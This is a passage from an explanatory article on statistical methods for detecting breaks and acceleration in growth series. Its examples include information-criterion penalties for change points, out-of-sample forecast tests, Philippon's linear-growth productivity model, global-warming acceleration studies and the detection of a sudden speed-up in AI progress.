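Hansen's test statistic was 5.66, which gave a p-value of 15 percent. Significance at the 10 percent level would have required 7.1, so Hansen could not reject a straight line. The kink would still have had the lower AIC, because a statistic of 5.66 improves the fit term by 5.6 points and the penalty for two extra parameters is only 4. Under BIC that penalty is 10.8, so the line would have had the lower BIC by about 5.

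The same method works for a growth series whose break date is found by searching. But Hansen's artificial errors are independent of one another, and he warns that the method doesn't account for the time-series nature of the data. If the errors in a series are correlated, the artificial errors need the same correlation.

### The date of a jump

If a kink really happened, then with enough data its estimated date is approximately normally distributed around the true date, and the ordinary AIC penalty of 2 is right for the date. This reasoning does not carry over to jumps in the level.

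Grønneberg, Hermansen and Hjort (2014) prove in *Estimation, Inference and Model Selection for Jump Regression Models* that, for a series that is flat, jumps once and is flat again, the error in the estimated date of the jump is inversely proportional to the number of measurements. The error in ordinary parameters, such as the level, is inversely proportional only to the square root of that number. Four times as many measurements over the same period therefore cut the error in the date to a quarter, but only halve the error in the level.

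A jump date needs a larger penalty than an ordinary parameter, even though it can be estimated so precisely. Moving the supposed date past one measurement transfers that measurement from one segment to the other, so the likelihood changes in random steps, and the search picks the date where chance has raised it most. Ninomiya (2014), in *Change-point model selection via AIC*, calculated how much this selection adds to the apparent fit. Each date adds three units of log-likelihood where an ordinary parameter adds one, so the AIC penalty for a jump date should be 6 instead of 2.

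A fourth curve in the worked example, a kink with a level jump at the same date, illustrates the effect. It has six parameters, including the error variance. If it brings the RSS down to 0.30, its ordinary AIC is −72.0, the best of the four. Raising the penalty for the date from 2 to 6 changes its AIC to −68.0, behind both the quadratic and the plain kink. Twenty measurements are few for a large-sample formula, but the direction of the correction is clear.

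BIC needs a similar repair. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *A Selective Review on Information Criteria in Multiple Change Point Detection*, describe simulations in which both ordinary AIC and ordinary BIC found too many breaks. Yao, who proposed BIC for this purpose in 1988, counted each date as one ordinary parameter. For a series whose average level shifts, each additional break then costs 2 ln n, half of it for the date and half for the new level. Zhang and Siegmund revised the penalty in 2007. For m breaks and a known error variance, their version is

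3m ln n + Σ ln rᵢ

where rᵢ is the fraction of the series that falls in each segment. For one break in the middle of 20 measurements, the cost rises from 6.0 to 7.6. With 1,000 measurements, it rises from 13.8 to 19.3.

None of these penalties can show that a series has no breaks because it is smooth. Grønneberg and colleagues caution that counting genuine jumps is a different task from approximating a smooth curve with flat steps. If every candidate is a piecewise model and the series accelerates smoothly, then with enough precise measurements any of the penalties will select a model with breaks, and the number of breaks will grow as the data improve.

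### Raw values, logarithms and correlated errors

The AIC of a model of the raw series can't be compared with the AIC of a model of its logarithm without a correction, because the raw model's RSS is in squared units, such as squared dollars, while the logarithmic model's RSS has no units. Converting 20 measurements from dollars to thousands of dollars lowers the raw model's AIC by 276 points and leaves the logarithmic model's AIC unchanged, so either model can have the lower AIC, depending on the units chosen.

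The two AICs can be compared once the logarithmic model's probability density is converted to one for the raw values. This adds 2 Σ ln yᵢ to that model's AIC. For the invented series in the first section (100, 200, 400, 1,600 and 6,400), the correction is 64 points, even with only five measurements. After the correction, changing the units shifts both AICs by the same amount.

The comparison is then fair, but it tests the assumption about errors as well as the curve. A model fitted to the raw values with errors of constant size penalizes a miss of 50 equally at 100 and at 6,400, so the latest measurements dominate the fit. If that model fits worse, the cause may be its error assumption rather than its curve. It's usually better to fit every curve to the logarithm of the data.

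Correlated errors do more damage because they are harder to notice. Entering each of the 20 measurements in the worked example twice would double the sample size and every RSS, and so double each difference in the fit term. The quadratic's lead over the straight line would grow from 6.1 to 14.2 points on AIC and from 5.1 to 12.5 on BIC, although the file would contain no new information. Neighbouring measurements with similar errors are partial duplicates, so they inflate the differences in the same way, but less.

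As a rough guide, if each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the next and the correlation fades geometrically, a long series contains about a third as much information about its trend as a series of the same length with independent errors. Dividing the quadratic's advantage in fit over the line by three leaves 2.7 points, which is barely more than the AIC penalty and less than the BIC penalty. A proper analysis would include the correlation in the likelihood and count its parameters in K.

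### Six technologies that did not grow exponentially

Nagy and colleagues took this precaution with their six series on computing, storage and bandwidth. Koh and Magee, who assembled the data in 2006, thought all six were roughly exponential and fitted straight lines to the logarithms. Nagy and colleagues kept only the record-setting values, because the historical data had many gaps and the best performance to date was easier to define. They then fitted the hyperbolic formula, letting the feedback exponent B take any value, including zero, at which growth is exponential.

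B was statistically significantly above zero in all six series. Davies's problem doesn't arise here, because B has a definite value, zero, when growth is exponential. The result is therefore good evidence that none of the six grew at a constant rate throughout. It is much weaker evidence of smooth acceleration, because every curve in the family bends smoothly or not at all, so a series with a single sharp upward kink would also tend to produce a positive B.

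Nagy and colleagues also compared the curves by BIC. The exponential had four parameters, the hyperbolic and double-exponential curves five each, and the kink six, including two in each for correlated errors. Despite its larger penalty, the kink had a better BIC than the hyperbolic curve in all of the six series except bandwidth in kilobits per second. The double exponential had a worse BIC than the hyperbolic curve in four of the six. Nagy and colleagues judged the differences much too small to rank the hyperbolic, double-exponential and kink curves.

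They also ran a standard likelihood-ratio test, which rejected the exponential in favour of the kink in all six series. The test treated the break date as an ordinary parameter, so its p-values are probably too small. The result for B is more reliable evidence against constant growth than this test.

Nagy and colleagues warned that comparing models on the data used to fit them is unreliable, even with a penalty for parameters. That warning applies to any reading of the BIC scores as narrowly favoring breaks. They also declined to interpret their break dates as technological revolutions, although the economist William Nordhaus, using his own data, had found a major break in computing speeds around the Second World War.

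Several of them later studied a wider range of technologies in a 2013 PLOS ONE paper. In MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology*, the engineer Erin Baker, who was not involved, singled out the result that Moore's law and Wright's law fit past data equally well. Under Moore's law, as used here, costs fall exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, they fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of total production. The two give the same cost curve if production grows exponentially, so here too a good fit to past data could not show which process was at work.

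*Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites the 2013 paper as evidence that exponential trends in technology are surprisingly common. That is compatible with the earlier rejection of constant growth, because a trend that bends over a century can look straight over a few decades.

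## Testing the curves on data they have not seen

An information criterion scores a curve on the same data used to fit it, with an adjustment for overfitting. In an out-of-sample test, the analyst sets aside part of the series, fits the curves to the rest and compares their predictions with the part set aside. For growth curves, that part should come after the training data, because competing curves differ most there.

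Random cross-validation, a common test in machine learning, does not preserve this order. It divides the measurements into random groups and predicts each group from the others, so, like leave-one-out cross-validation, it mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps. For the three curves fitted to the invented series, it would measure only their small differences before year 40 and none of the later divergence. Correlated errors make it more misleading, because a flexible curve that bends to follow a run of good years appears to predict a hidden year in the middle of the run.

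### Expanding-window validation

The usual remedy imitates a forecaster who returns to the problem each time a new measurement arrives:

1. Choose a minimum training set, starting from the beginning of the series.
2. Fit every candidate curve to the training set alone.
3. Predict the later measurements, up to a chosen horizon, and record the errors.
4. Add the next measurement to the training set and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to predict.
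5. Average each curve's errors over all the windows.

The minimum training set must be large enough to estimate the parameters of the most flexible curve. Epoch AI, which used this procedure to compare eight curves for AI progress, chose starting dates that gave each curve at least four or five data points. That is very few for a kink, because its trend alone has four parameters, and its first forecasts may be far off. A larger minimum avoids this but leaves fewer windows to score.

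An expanding window also keeps every old measurement, which helps estimate slow curvature but delays the response to a break. A forecaster can instead drop the oldest measurements or give recent ones more weight. *Forecasting* describes productivity forecasts for Britain that let the long-term trend adjust to recent data. Five years ahead, their typical error was on average more than 75 percent smaller than that of the Office for Budget Responsibility's official forecasts.

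A short horizon gives many forecasts to score, but the curves hardly differ over it. In *Additive Growth*, the economist Thomas Philippon (2023) estimates how long a horizon he needs to tell exponential growth from growth in a straight line. Suppose both curves start at 1 and grow by 2 percent a year at first, and each measurement has an error of about 0.01. After t years the gap between them is roughly (0.02t)²/2, so it takes ten years to reach 0.02, or two typical errors. But a 36-year test period contains only three separate ten-year forecasts. Researchers who choose the horizon after seeing the results can often choose which curve wins. Epoch AI computed errors at five horizons, from the next data point to 12 months, and named six months as its main horizon in advance.

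The usual error measure is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, which can change which curve scores better. If one curve misses by 0.1 three times and by 0.9 once, while another misses by 0.4 every time, the first has the smaller average error (0.3 against 0.4) but the larger RMSE (0.46 against 0.40). Break models often have errors like the first curve's, mostly small with an occasional large one. When errors are measured in raw units, the largest values also dominate the score, just as they dominate a fit.

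When measurements arrive irregularly, the researcher has to decide whether to weight each measurement or each day equally. If five AI models come out in one month and one in the next, an average over models gives the first month five times the weight. Epoch AI also scored forecasts day by day, using interpolated values between releases. Interpolation is safer in scoring than in training, because an interpolated value already contains information about the next release.

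Each window needs its own search for a break date, using only that window's data. In *Trends in productivity*, a New South Wales Treasury paper, Jenner and Wheeler (2023) fitted an exponential curve with a break in 1966 to American productivity from 1947 to 1983 and tested it on later years, but they had found the break date using the entire series, including the test years. Information from the test years also leaks in when a researcher chooses the candidate curves after looking at the whole chart, and refitting cannot remove it.

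### How the curves win and lose

The table shows ten-year forecasts for the invented series, which is measured every year without error and whose doubling time drops from ten years to five in year 20. Each entry is the forecast divided by the true value.

| Last year of training data | Exponential | Quadratic | Kink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
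| 30 | 0.45 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 1.69 | 1.00 |

A break model cannot predict a break from data that end before it. The data up to year 20 lie on a straight line, so all three models predict 800 for year 30, when the series reaches 1,600. If growth had already been rising gradually before the break, the quadratic would have had a smaller error than the kink. With five more years of data, the kink's forecast is exactly right, though it would need more data if the series were noisy. Philippon (2022), in the first version of *Additive Growth*, thinks that a statistician tracking British growth would not have recognised a break in 1830 until about 1850.

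The quadratic first underestimates the new growth rate and then overestimates it, because it fits the break as acceleration that will continue. In between, its forecasts happen to be nearly right. If the record had stopped at year 40, the last forecast to score would have been the one from year 30, and the quadratic would have looked almost as good as the kink model. The kink model's good forecasts after year 20 also don't show that it would predict another break.

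A hyperbolic curve can forecast better than its rivals for years and then fail abruptly. Suppose growth follows a hyperbola with a feedback exponent of 0.55 until it reaches 10 percent a year, and then stays at 10 percent. When the growth rate stops rising, the hyperbola's five-year forecast is 9 percent too high, its ten-year forecast is 57 percent too high, and its fifteen-year forecast is more than five times the true value. A test with a short horizon would barely detect the failure at first. If the curve's end date falls within the horizon, the curve has no finite forecast for later dates, and the researcher needs to decide in advance how to score it.

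A logistic curve tends to fail in the opposite order. When it is fitted to noisy data from before the midpoint, the estimated ceiling is usually too low, so the logistic may predict worse than an exponential in window after window even though growth will eventually level off. If every window ends before the midpoint, the exponential's better score is not evidence against a ceiling.

### A few late measurements can decide the ranking

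Because windows overlap, a test with many windows contains much less evidence than it seems to. With 20 measurements, a minimum training set of five, and forecasts of every later measurement, the sixth measurement is scored once and the twentieth 15 times. The last five account for 65 of the 120 errors. They also tend to contribute the largest errors, because many of their forecasts were made many measurements earlier. Limiting the forecast horizon reduces this imbalance, but neighbouring forecasts still share most of their training data and often miss the same unexpected changes.

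Jenner and Wheeler fitted straight-line growth to Australian data over a succession of overlapping periods, the first starting in 1937 and the last in 1957. The typical error was 0.15 for forecasts ten years ahead but only 0.07 for forecasts 25 years ahead. Errors normally grow with distance, so the improvement probably reflects the particular years that the longer forecasts happened to reach.

To check whether a ranking is stable, the researcher can leave out each measurement in turn, repeat the test and see whether the winner changes. Epoch AI counts a curve among the best if it beats the original winner in at least 5 percent of these repeats, so with 20 measurements, one reversal is enough. For daily data, Epoch AI instead removes blocks of 10 percent of the data, because the days on either side of a single missing day contain almost the same information. It describes the method as approximate,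 not as a formal test. The check shows when a ranking depends on a single measurement, but not when it depends on a run of good years longer than the block.

### Where each new measurement fell

Some models predict a whole distribution instead of a single value. For these there is a further check, which converts each new measurement into its percentile in the distribution predicted for it:

u = F(y)

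Here F(y) is the probability the model, fitted without the measurement, assigned to a value no higher than y. If the model is right, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth of them in each tenth of the range. A run of percentiles near 1 means the series keeps growing faster than the model predicts. The model's ranges are too wide if the percentiles cluster around 0.5, and too narrow if they cluster near both 0 and 1.

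Suppose a model predicts a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile for each of 20 measurements. About two measurements should fall outside their ranges, and if the forecasts are independent, five or more will do so only 4 percent of the time. Forecasts one step ahead come closest to being independent. With yearly forecasts ten years ahead, one lasting surprise can push ten measurements in a row towards the same end of their predicted ranges. Roodman applied this check to his model of world output.

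An RMSE only ranks the candidates, whereas the percentile check can show that all of them are bad. To rank models that predict distributions, forecasters usually add up the log densities each model assigns to the measurements, as in the leave-one-out score, but use only measurements that come after the training data. This log score rewards a narrow distribution close to the measured value and heavily penalises a narrow one far from it.

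### Philippon's test of productivity growth

Philippon's study applies these methods to total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that hours worked and capital do not explain. In the standard formula for output Y,

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

K is capital, L is labour, α is capital's share and A is TFP. Economists usually assume that A grows exponentially. Its growth rate has fallen in the rich countries, so an exponential model needs one or more downward breaks to fit the data. Philippon proposes instead that A rises by a constant amount b each year. Its growth rate, b/A, then falls smoothly as A rises, so the slowdown does not require a break.

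He first fitted both curves to American data from 1947 to 1983 and used them to predict 1984 to 2019. With TFP set at 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year, which is 2.45 percent growth at first and half that once TFP has doubled. The two curves fitted the first period about equally well, but the linear forecast was much better. In Jenner and Wheeler's replication, the exponential was 27 percent too high by 2019, and the linear curve was within 2 percent. The exponential with a break in 1966 was 13 percent too low, even though its break date was chosen using data that included the test years.

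That test depends on a single dividing year, so Philippon also made forecasts from every year, with trends that adapt:

new trend = (1 − ζ)·old trend + ζ·latest change

The change is an amount in the linear model and a growth rate in the exponential model. With ζ = 0.05, the trend responds to the latest year about as much as a 20-year moving average does, so both models can adjust to a break without searching for its date. The next table gives the RMSE of these forecasts with this ζ, as a percentage of average TFP.

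| Data | Horizon | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1890–2019 | 10 years | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| United States, 1890–2019 | 20 years | 14.5 | 20.9 |
| United States, 1947–2019 | 10 years | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| United States, 1947–2019 | 20 years | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| 23 countries, 1890–2019 | 10 years | 13.0 | 17.1 |
| 23 countries, 1950–2019 | 10 years | 10.2 | 16.2 |

After several good years, the exponential model projects that growth will compound, and it repeatedly overshoots. The linear model also performed better with ζ = 0.1 and, for postwar America, when Philippon measured errors in logarithms.

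Philippon then asked how often chance would produce such a result. He simulated 5,000 histories of 73 years in which growth was exponential, with the average and volatility of postwar America, and ran the same test on each. The linear model won in about a quarter of them, but by more than 1.5 percentage points in only 2 percent, or 4 percent among histories that happened to include a slowdown. The actual margin at ten years was 1.6 points. This method handles overlapping windows well because the simulated tests overlap in the same way. But every simulated history had a constant average growth rate, so the result is evidence against steady exponential growth and provides little evidence about exponential growth with a break.

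Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (*Is Growth Additive?*, 2026) address that gap with models that predict whole distributions. They started with a 90 percent probability on the exponential model and updated it using log scores for forecasts ten years ahead. They damped the updating because the standard formula would turn a log-score difference of 3, which noisy data can easily produce, into odds of 20 to 1. The American data remained inconclusive until about 1960. Growth had been slow before the First World War, so the two curves hardly differed, and then the yearly gains jumped in the 1930s, which looked like the compounding that the exponential model predicts. By 2022, the end of the data, the weight on the linear model was close to 1.

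The result was the same when Jones and colleagues gave each model two breaks, and when they gave the linear model one and the exponential two. However, they appear to have estimated those break dates from the full series, so these comparisons are not strict forecasting tests. The linear model had the smaller ten-year error in all but one of the 23 countries. The exception is Greece in the table of results but Ireland in the text.

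### Objections to the linear model

*Report likelihood ratios*, a blog post about the 2022 paper, argues that much of the linear model's advantage comes from its assumption about noise. Year-to-year swings in the American growth rate have shrunk since the 1950s. A linear model with errors of constant size implies this decline, because the same error is a smaller share of a larger TFP, whereas a standard exponential model assumes swings of constant percentage size. The observed values since 1954 were about 50 times as probable under the linear model as under the exponential. Once both models allowed volatility to decline, the ratio fell to 1.56, which would raise the probability of the linear model from 50 percent to only 61 percent for someone who started with even odds.

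This is a serious objection to claims based on yearly changes. It has less force against the RMSE results, which depend on how far the forecasts were from the actual values, not on the predicted spread. Jones and colleagues also tested versions in which volatility could shift up to three times, and the linear model still ended with nearly all the weight. They used a longer period and a ten-year horizon, so the two results do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that most of the evidence comes from the long-run path, which contains only a few independent decades.

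Many curves also lie between a straight line and an exponential. Jones and colleagues accept that they could not reject a model that curves upward more weakly than the exponential. The abstract of their NBER working paper limits the American finding to growth that is "conditionally additive". A commenter on The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* doubts the measure itself, because TFP is a residual from a formula that is certainly too simple. The commenter adds that poorer countries are expected to slow down as they catch up, so their slowdowns are weak evidence about countries at the technological frontier. Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2016), in *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, avoid the problem with TFP by studying output per person in 18 mature economies from 1960 to 2013, and they too doubt that growth is exponential.

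Over longer periods the linear model also needs breaks. Philippon finds one in American data around 1933, when the yearly gain more than tripled, and earlier ones in Britain around 1650 and 1830. He estimated the British dates from the full series and says they are not real-time forecasts. *Report likelihood ratios* compared a linear and an exponential model with breaks in the same years and found that the British data strongly favoured the exponential, although its author distrusts the exact ratio because the program had trouble with the fitting. The commenter on *Is growth linear, not exponential?* also simulated 133 years of exponential growth and found that a line with one break consistently fitted the data better than the exponential that had generated them. A good fit with breaks is therefore weak evidence for the linear model, and the forecasts after 1947 are much stronger evidence.

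Philippon suggests that a new break has a 0.5 to 1 percent chance of occurring each year, which implies a 39 to 63 percent chance of at least one in the next century. The Roots of Progress objects that a constant yearly probability would not explain why breaks seem to have become larger and more frequent, and that the model has no rule for the size of the next one. Philippon's linear forecasts can therefore be useful for a few decades ahead, but they do not show how productivity grows over centuries.

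## When the data can tell the two apart

No score or forecasting test can separate two curves that are too close together relative to the errors in the data. A researcher can calculate the distance between the curves before fitting anything, from the length of the record and the size and date of the suspected change. Telling a kink from a quadratic can take more than ten times as many measurements as detecting that growth has sped up.

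### How well a parabola imitates a kink

The following calculation is original, and its noise level is an assumption. Suppose a record of length T has many evenly spaced measurements and the growth rate jumps by Δ exactly halfway through. If t is the time since the break, the jump adds Δ·max(0, t) to the logarithm of the series, which equals Δ·t/2 + Δ·|t|/2. A quadratic can match the linear term Δ·t/2 exactly, so only the V-shaped term Δ·|t|/2 causes a misfit.

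Now measure time so that the record runs from x = −1 to x = 1. The V-shaped part becomes (ΔT/4)·|x|, and the least-squares parabola for |x| is

3/16 + (15/16)·x²

The average squared distance between this parabola and |x| is 1/192. The root mean square gap between the kink and the best quadratic is therefore

(ΔT/4)·√(1/192) ≈ 0.018·Δ·T

The best straight line misses the kink by 0.072·Δ·T, exactly four times as much.

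*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points to a possible fall in the doubling time of METR's time horizons from seven months to four during 2024, which gives a realistic size for Δ. If a four-year record has such a fall in the middle, the growth rate rises from 1.19 to 2.08 log units a year, so Δ is 0.89 and Δ·T is 3.56. The gap is then 0.064 log units, or about 7 percent. The parabola is 18 percent above the kink at the break, 12 percent above it at both ends, and up to 7 percent below it in between.

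Assume that each measurement has an independent error of 0.4 log units, so a typical one is either half as high again as the trend or a third below it. If the kink is the true curve, the quadratic's AIC will on average be worse by

n·ln(1 + 0.0643²/0.4²) ≈ 0.0255·n

where n is the number of measurements. The penalties cancel if the researcher knows the break date, because both curves then have the same number of parameters. A lead of 10, decisive by Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb, takes about 390 measurements, or about 430 if the researcher has to estimate the date and the usual large-sample rule applies.

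That lead is an average. Even with 390 measurements, the quadratic would score better by chance about 6 percent of the time. With 40 measurements, the expected lead is one point, and the kink scores better only about 70 percent of the time. By contrast, about 30 measurements are enough to give the kink an expected lead of 10 points over a straight line.

The forecasts diverge much faster than the fits. The quadratic's forecast is twice as high as the kink's one year after the record ends, and 5.6 times as high after two years.

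### Noise, span, position and waiting

Halving the noise to 0.2 log units cuts the required number of measurements from 390 to about 100, and halving it again cuts it to about 30. Adding measurements of the same quality helps much less, since doubling their number only doubles the expected lead. Even that gain requires the measurements to have independent errors, and many measurements from the same four years are likely to share some errors.

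The gap between the curves grows in proportion to the record's span, T, and so does the number of measurements if the sampling rate stays the same. The expected lead therefore grows roughly with the cube of T, as long as the break stays in the middle and nothing else changes.

The position of the break has a less obvious effect. If a fraction p of the record comes before the break and a fraction q after it, the gap between the kink and the best quadratic is

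Δ·T·√(p³q³·(1/3 − 5pq/4))

For the best straight line, the gap is Δ·T·√(p³q³/3). The table applies both formulas to the four-year example, with a known break date and noise of 0.4. The last two columns give the number of measurements needed for an expected AIC lead of 10.

| Share of record before the break | Gap to line | Gap to quadratic | Needed against line | Needed against quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
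| 50% | 0.257 | 0.064 | 30 | 390 |
| 75% | 0.167 | 0.091 | 70 | 200 |
| 90% | 0.056 | 0.045 | 580 | 790 |

A break in the middle of the record is the easiest to detect, but it is one of the harder ones to tell from smooth acceleration. Once the straight-line trend is removed, the break looks like a V and smooth acceleration looks like a parabola, and both are symmetrical. A quadratic fits worst when the break comes about 28 or 72 percent of the way through, so breaks there are the easiest to tell from smooth acceleration. When a break is close to either end, there is too little data on one side of it to show that growth changed at all.

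Waiting lengthens the record, adds measurements and moves the break away from the middle. With ten measurements a year, the expected lead over the quadratic is 1.0 at the end of the four years. It rises to 2.8 after one more year, 6.2 after two and 10.5 after three. If growth keeps to its new rate, waiting three years therefore helps as much as taking more than 300 extra measurements within the original four years.

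These figures compare just two curves. Choosing among several smooth bends is even harder. The 29 measurements of water flowing down an incline were precise enough to rule out a kink, but not to show which kind of smooth bend was correct. Ferreira and Zocchi fitted three symmetrical bends with five parameters each, and all three remained plausible. They also warn that in small samples, slight changes in the measurements can greatly alter the fitted bend.

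### The example of global warming

Climate scientists have faced the same problem with global temperature, which has risen roughly in a straight line since the 1970s, so the mathematics is the same as for the logarithm of a growing series. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, looked for a later change of slope in four records that ended in 2023. In one record, the best candidate was a 53 percent rise in 2012, from 0.019 to 0.029°C a year. Because temperature varies naturally from year to year and the date of the change was not fixed in advance, the new slope would have had to reach 0.039°C a year to be statistically significant.

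They then calculated how large an increase would have to be for anyone to detect it, depending on when it began and how long scientists kept measuring.

| Start of faster warming | Data to 2024 | Data to 2030 | Data to 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 67% | 61% | 55% |
| 2010 | 84% | 58% | 39% |

For a break in 2015 and data to 2024, the threshold is 133 percent. Waiting for more data lowers the threshold a great deal for a break in 2010 but little for one in 1990, because the analysis by Beaulieu and colleagues begins in 1970 and the period before a 1990 break will always be only twenty years long. They add that the thresholds would be lower if independent evidence, such as satellite data, fixed the date of the break in advance. When they deliberately ignored the correlation between neighbouring years, their method found several false changes after 1970.

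Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, reduced the noise instead of waiting. They estimated the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and solar variation on temperature and subtracted them. With the unadjusted data to 2024, neither a quadratic nor a kink beat a straight line at 95 percent confidence. With the adjusted data, the quadratic did so at more than 98 percent and the kink at more than 99 percent, in all five records. They simulated the search for the kink's date, as Hansen did for government debt.

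The two successful curves give different estimates of the current warming rate. In NASA's record, the quadratic gives 0.27°C a decade and the kink gives 0.36°C, each with a standard error of 0.03. Foster and Rahmstorf stress that rejecting a straight line does not confirm the curve used to reject it. They prefer the kink's estimate because it agrees better with straight lines fitted to moving ten-year windows.

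The slope over a short recent window is reasonable evidence about the recent rate but weaker evidence of a sudden change, because such slopes are very noisy and a ten-year window spreads any sudden change over ten years. Haigh, Wahl and colleagues (2014), in *Timescales for detecting a significant acceleration in sea level rise*, examined the effect of noise by extending twelve sea-level records to 2100 with simulated data. On a path to half a metre of rise by 2100, ten-year windows were unlikely to reveal an unprecedented rate in any record before the end of the century. Forty-year windows revealed one in the global record by the early 2020s. Their quadratic fits also depended heavily on the starting date. New York and Brest showed significant acceleration over their full records, but not when the fits began in 1880 or 1900.

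Haigh and colleagues concluded that understanding and removing natural variation is the most important way to detect a change early. But the adjustment has its own errors. In *How robust is our accelerometer?*, Lenssen (2026) calls the warming study's methods generally sound but objects that its tests omit the uncertainty in the subtracted effects. The stated confidence levels are therefore probably somewhat too high. Foster and Rahmstorf themselves accept that some of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024 may remain in the adjusted data.

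### How soon a doubled pace of AI progress would show

Ho and colleagues asked a similar question about AI. To find out whether the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index would reveal a sudden acceleration, they simulated one:

1. Let the abilities of new models rise in a straight line until a chosen date and then rise two, four or eight times as fast.
2. Let the difficulty of new tests keep rising at the old rate.
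3. Give each model a random quarter of the tests, and add noise.
4. Estimate the models' abilities from the test results alone.
5. Fit a line with one kink to the best models, estimating its date, and raise an alarm if the slope ratio exceeds a threshold.

When noise was moderate and all new models accelerated, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which became 4.1 times as long on average when noise rose from half to four times the baseline. Detection was 27 percent faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference to detection time.

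Detection within two or three months seems very fast beside the figures above, but the simulated data were plentiful and precise. One set of example values in the paper has 600 models over ten years and noise of 0.05 points, less than two months of progress at the initial pace. The time-horizon example has noise of 0.4 log units, or four months of progress at the old rate. The paper's printed formula also adds noise to abilities only before the acceleration. That may be a misprint, but if the simulations followed it, the reported detection times are too short.

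The method also raised false alarms in an average of 38 percent of simulations without acceleration, ranging from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of observation. Suppose a real doubling occurs in one monitoring period out of ten and always triggers the alarm. At the average false-alarm rate, about 23 percent of alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

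An alarm would not show that progress had changed suddenly. Every simulated acceleration was a kink, and the only curve fitted was also a kink. If the rate of improvement climbed steadily to five times its initial value, its average would be twice as high in the second half of the record as in the first, and the best-fitting kink at the midpoint would have a slope ratio of 2. The simulations therefore test how quickly the method detects acceleration, not whether it can identify the acceleration's shape. Epoch AI's summary of the paper acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous and need methods designed for them.

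### Interpolation and smoothing

Like measurement error and natural variation, the way researchers prepare a series can create or hide a break. More data of the same kind will not correct errors introduced by that preparation.

Estimates of the distant past often exist only for scattered years, and researchers fill the gaps by interpolation. A smooth curve through the estimates removes any break between them. Straight lines on a logarithmic scale put breaks at the years that have estimates. Suppose growth jumps from 1 to 2 percent a year in year 20, but estimates exist only for years 0, 15, 30 and 45. The interpolated series grows by 1 percent a year until year 15, by 1.67 percent from year 15 to year 30 and by 2 percent after that. It has two small breaks, in years 15 and 30, instead of one large break in year 20, so it looks like gradual acceleration.

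Gaps in the data also make it harder to tell a jump in level from a change of slope. *Estimating and Testing Kinks in Panel Data Models* (2026) points out that when data arrive at separate dates, a model with kinks can exactly reproduce a level break by joining the two observed levels with a straight line. In yearly data, for example, a jump on one day in June looks the same as twelve months of very fast growth.

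Counting interpolated values as measurements inflates differences in AIC, as duplicated measurements do. *Interpolation and correlation* (2021) shows that interpolation changes how neighbouring values correlate, and that ignoring this can lead to spurious results. Dezhbakhsh and Levy (1994) warn in *Periodic Properties of Interpolated Time Series* that conventional statistical inference may be invalid for interpolated series.

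In *Interpolation and Prewar-Postwar Output Volatility and Shock-Persistence Debate* (2026), the same economists show that linear interpolation makes a series less volatile. Economists often attribute the greater volatility of American output before the Second World War to interpolation in the older figures, but the real difference between the two periods was probably even larger than it appears. More generally, when an early record is interpolated and the later one is measured yearly, the past tends to look too calm.

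In the oldest data, the shape of the growth curve may come entirely from an assumption. Equitable Growth describes two ways to estimate world income per person before 1820. One projects income per person backwards from a fitted relationship between income and population growth. The other, which the economic historian Angus Maddison preferred, assumes that income per person was constant in Asia and Africa from 1500 to 1820. Fitting a curve to either series therefore partly tests the assumption used to construct it.

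Smoothing has a similar effect to interpolation. If the logarithm of a series has a kink, a centred ten-year moving average turns it into a bent cable with a bend exactly ten years wide. Ghysels and Perron (1996), in *The effect of linear filters on dynamic time series with structural change*, warn that many standard filters tend to disguise instability in this way, including those in X-11, a widely used program for removing seasonal patterns. But filters may also make a break appear where there was none. Ermini, in *A Tale of Three Seasonal Adjustment Procedures*, found a break in Sweden's output in 1980 using data adjusted by X-11, but not using unadjusted data or data combined into longer periods. Ermini thinks it plausible that the filter produced the break.

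### Totals, records and averages

Adding regions together can also hide breaks, as we saw with the bent cable. Suppose five regions of equal size each grow by 1 percent a year and then switch abruptly to 3 percent, one region every twenty years starting in year 0. The total grows by an average of 1.5 percent a year over the first twenty years, then by 2.0, 2.5 and 2.8 percent over the next three twenty-year periods, and by 3 percent after year 80. No single switch raises total growth by more than 0.4 percentage points. A researcher with only the total would reasonably call this a smooth acceleration. That describes the total well but misses the abrupt switches that caused it, which would be obvious in data for the separate regions.

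Keeping only the record-holder at each date has the opposite effect. If one family of AI models improves slowly and another starts lower but improves faster, the chart of the best model has a sharp kink where the second overtakes the first, even though neither has changed pace. The kink is a real break in the best available ability, but it is not evidence that any line of research sped up on that date.

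The set of series in an average can change too. Haigh and colleagues caution that gaps in individual tide-gauge records can produce spurious accelerations in the average. An economic total can be distorted in the same way when a fast-growing country enters the database halfway through. A simple check is to recalculate the total or average using only the series that cover the whole period.

### Changing the vertical scale

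A logarithmic scale straightens an exponential curve, and plotting y^(−B) straightens a hyperbolic curve with feedback exponent B. Some smooth change of scale will straighten any steadily rising smooth curve, but none will straighten a curve with a kink.

Let f(t) be the series and h a smooth, increasing function that converts it to a new scale. The slope on the new scale is

h′(f)·f′(t)

At a kink, f′ jumps from one value to another, but h′(f) has the same value immediately before and after. It therefore cancels out of the slope ratio, which is the same on every smooth scale. The curvature is

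h″(f)·f′(t)² + h′(f)·f″(t)

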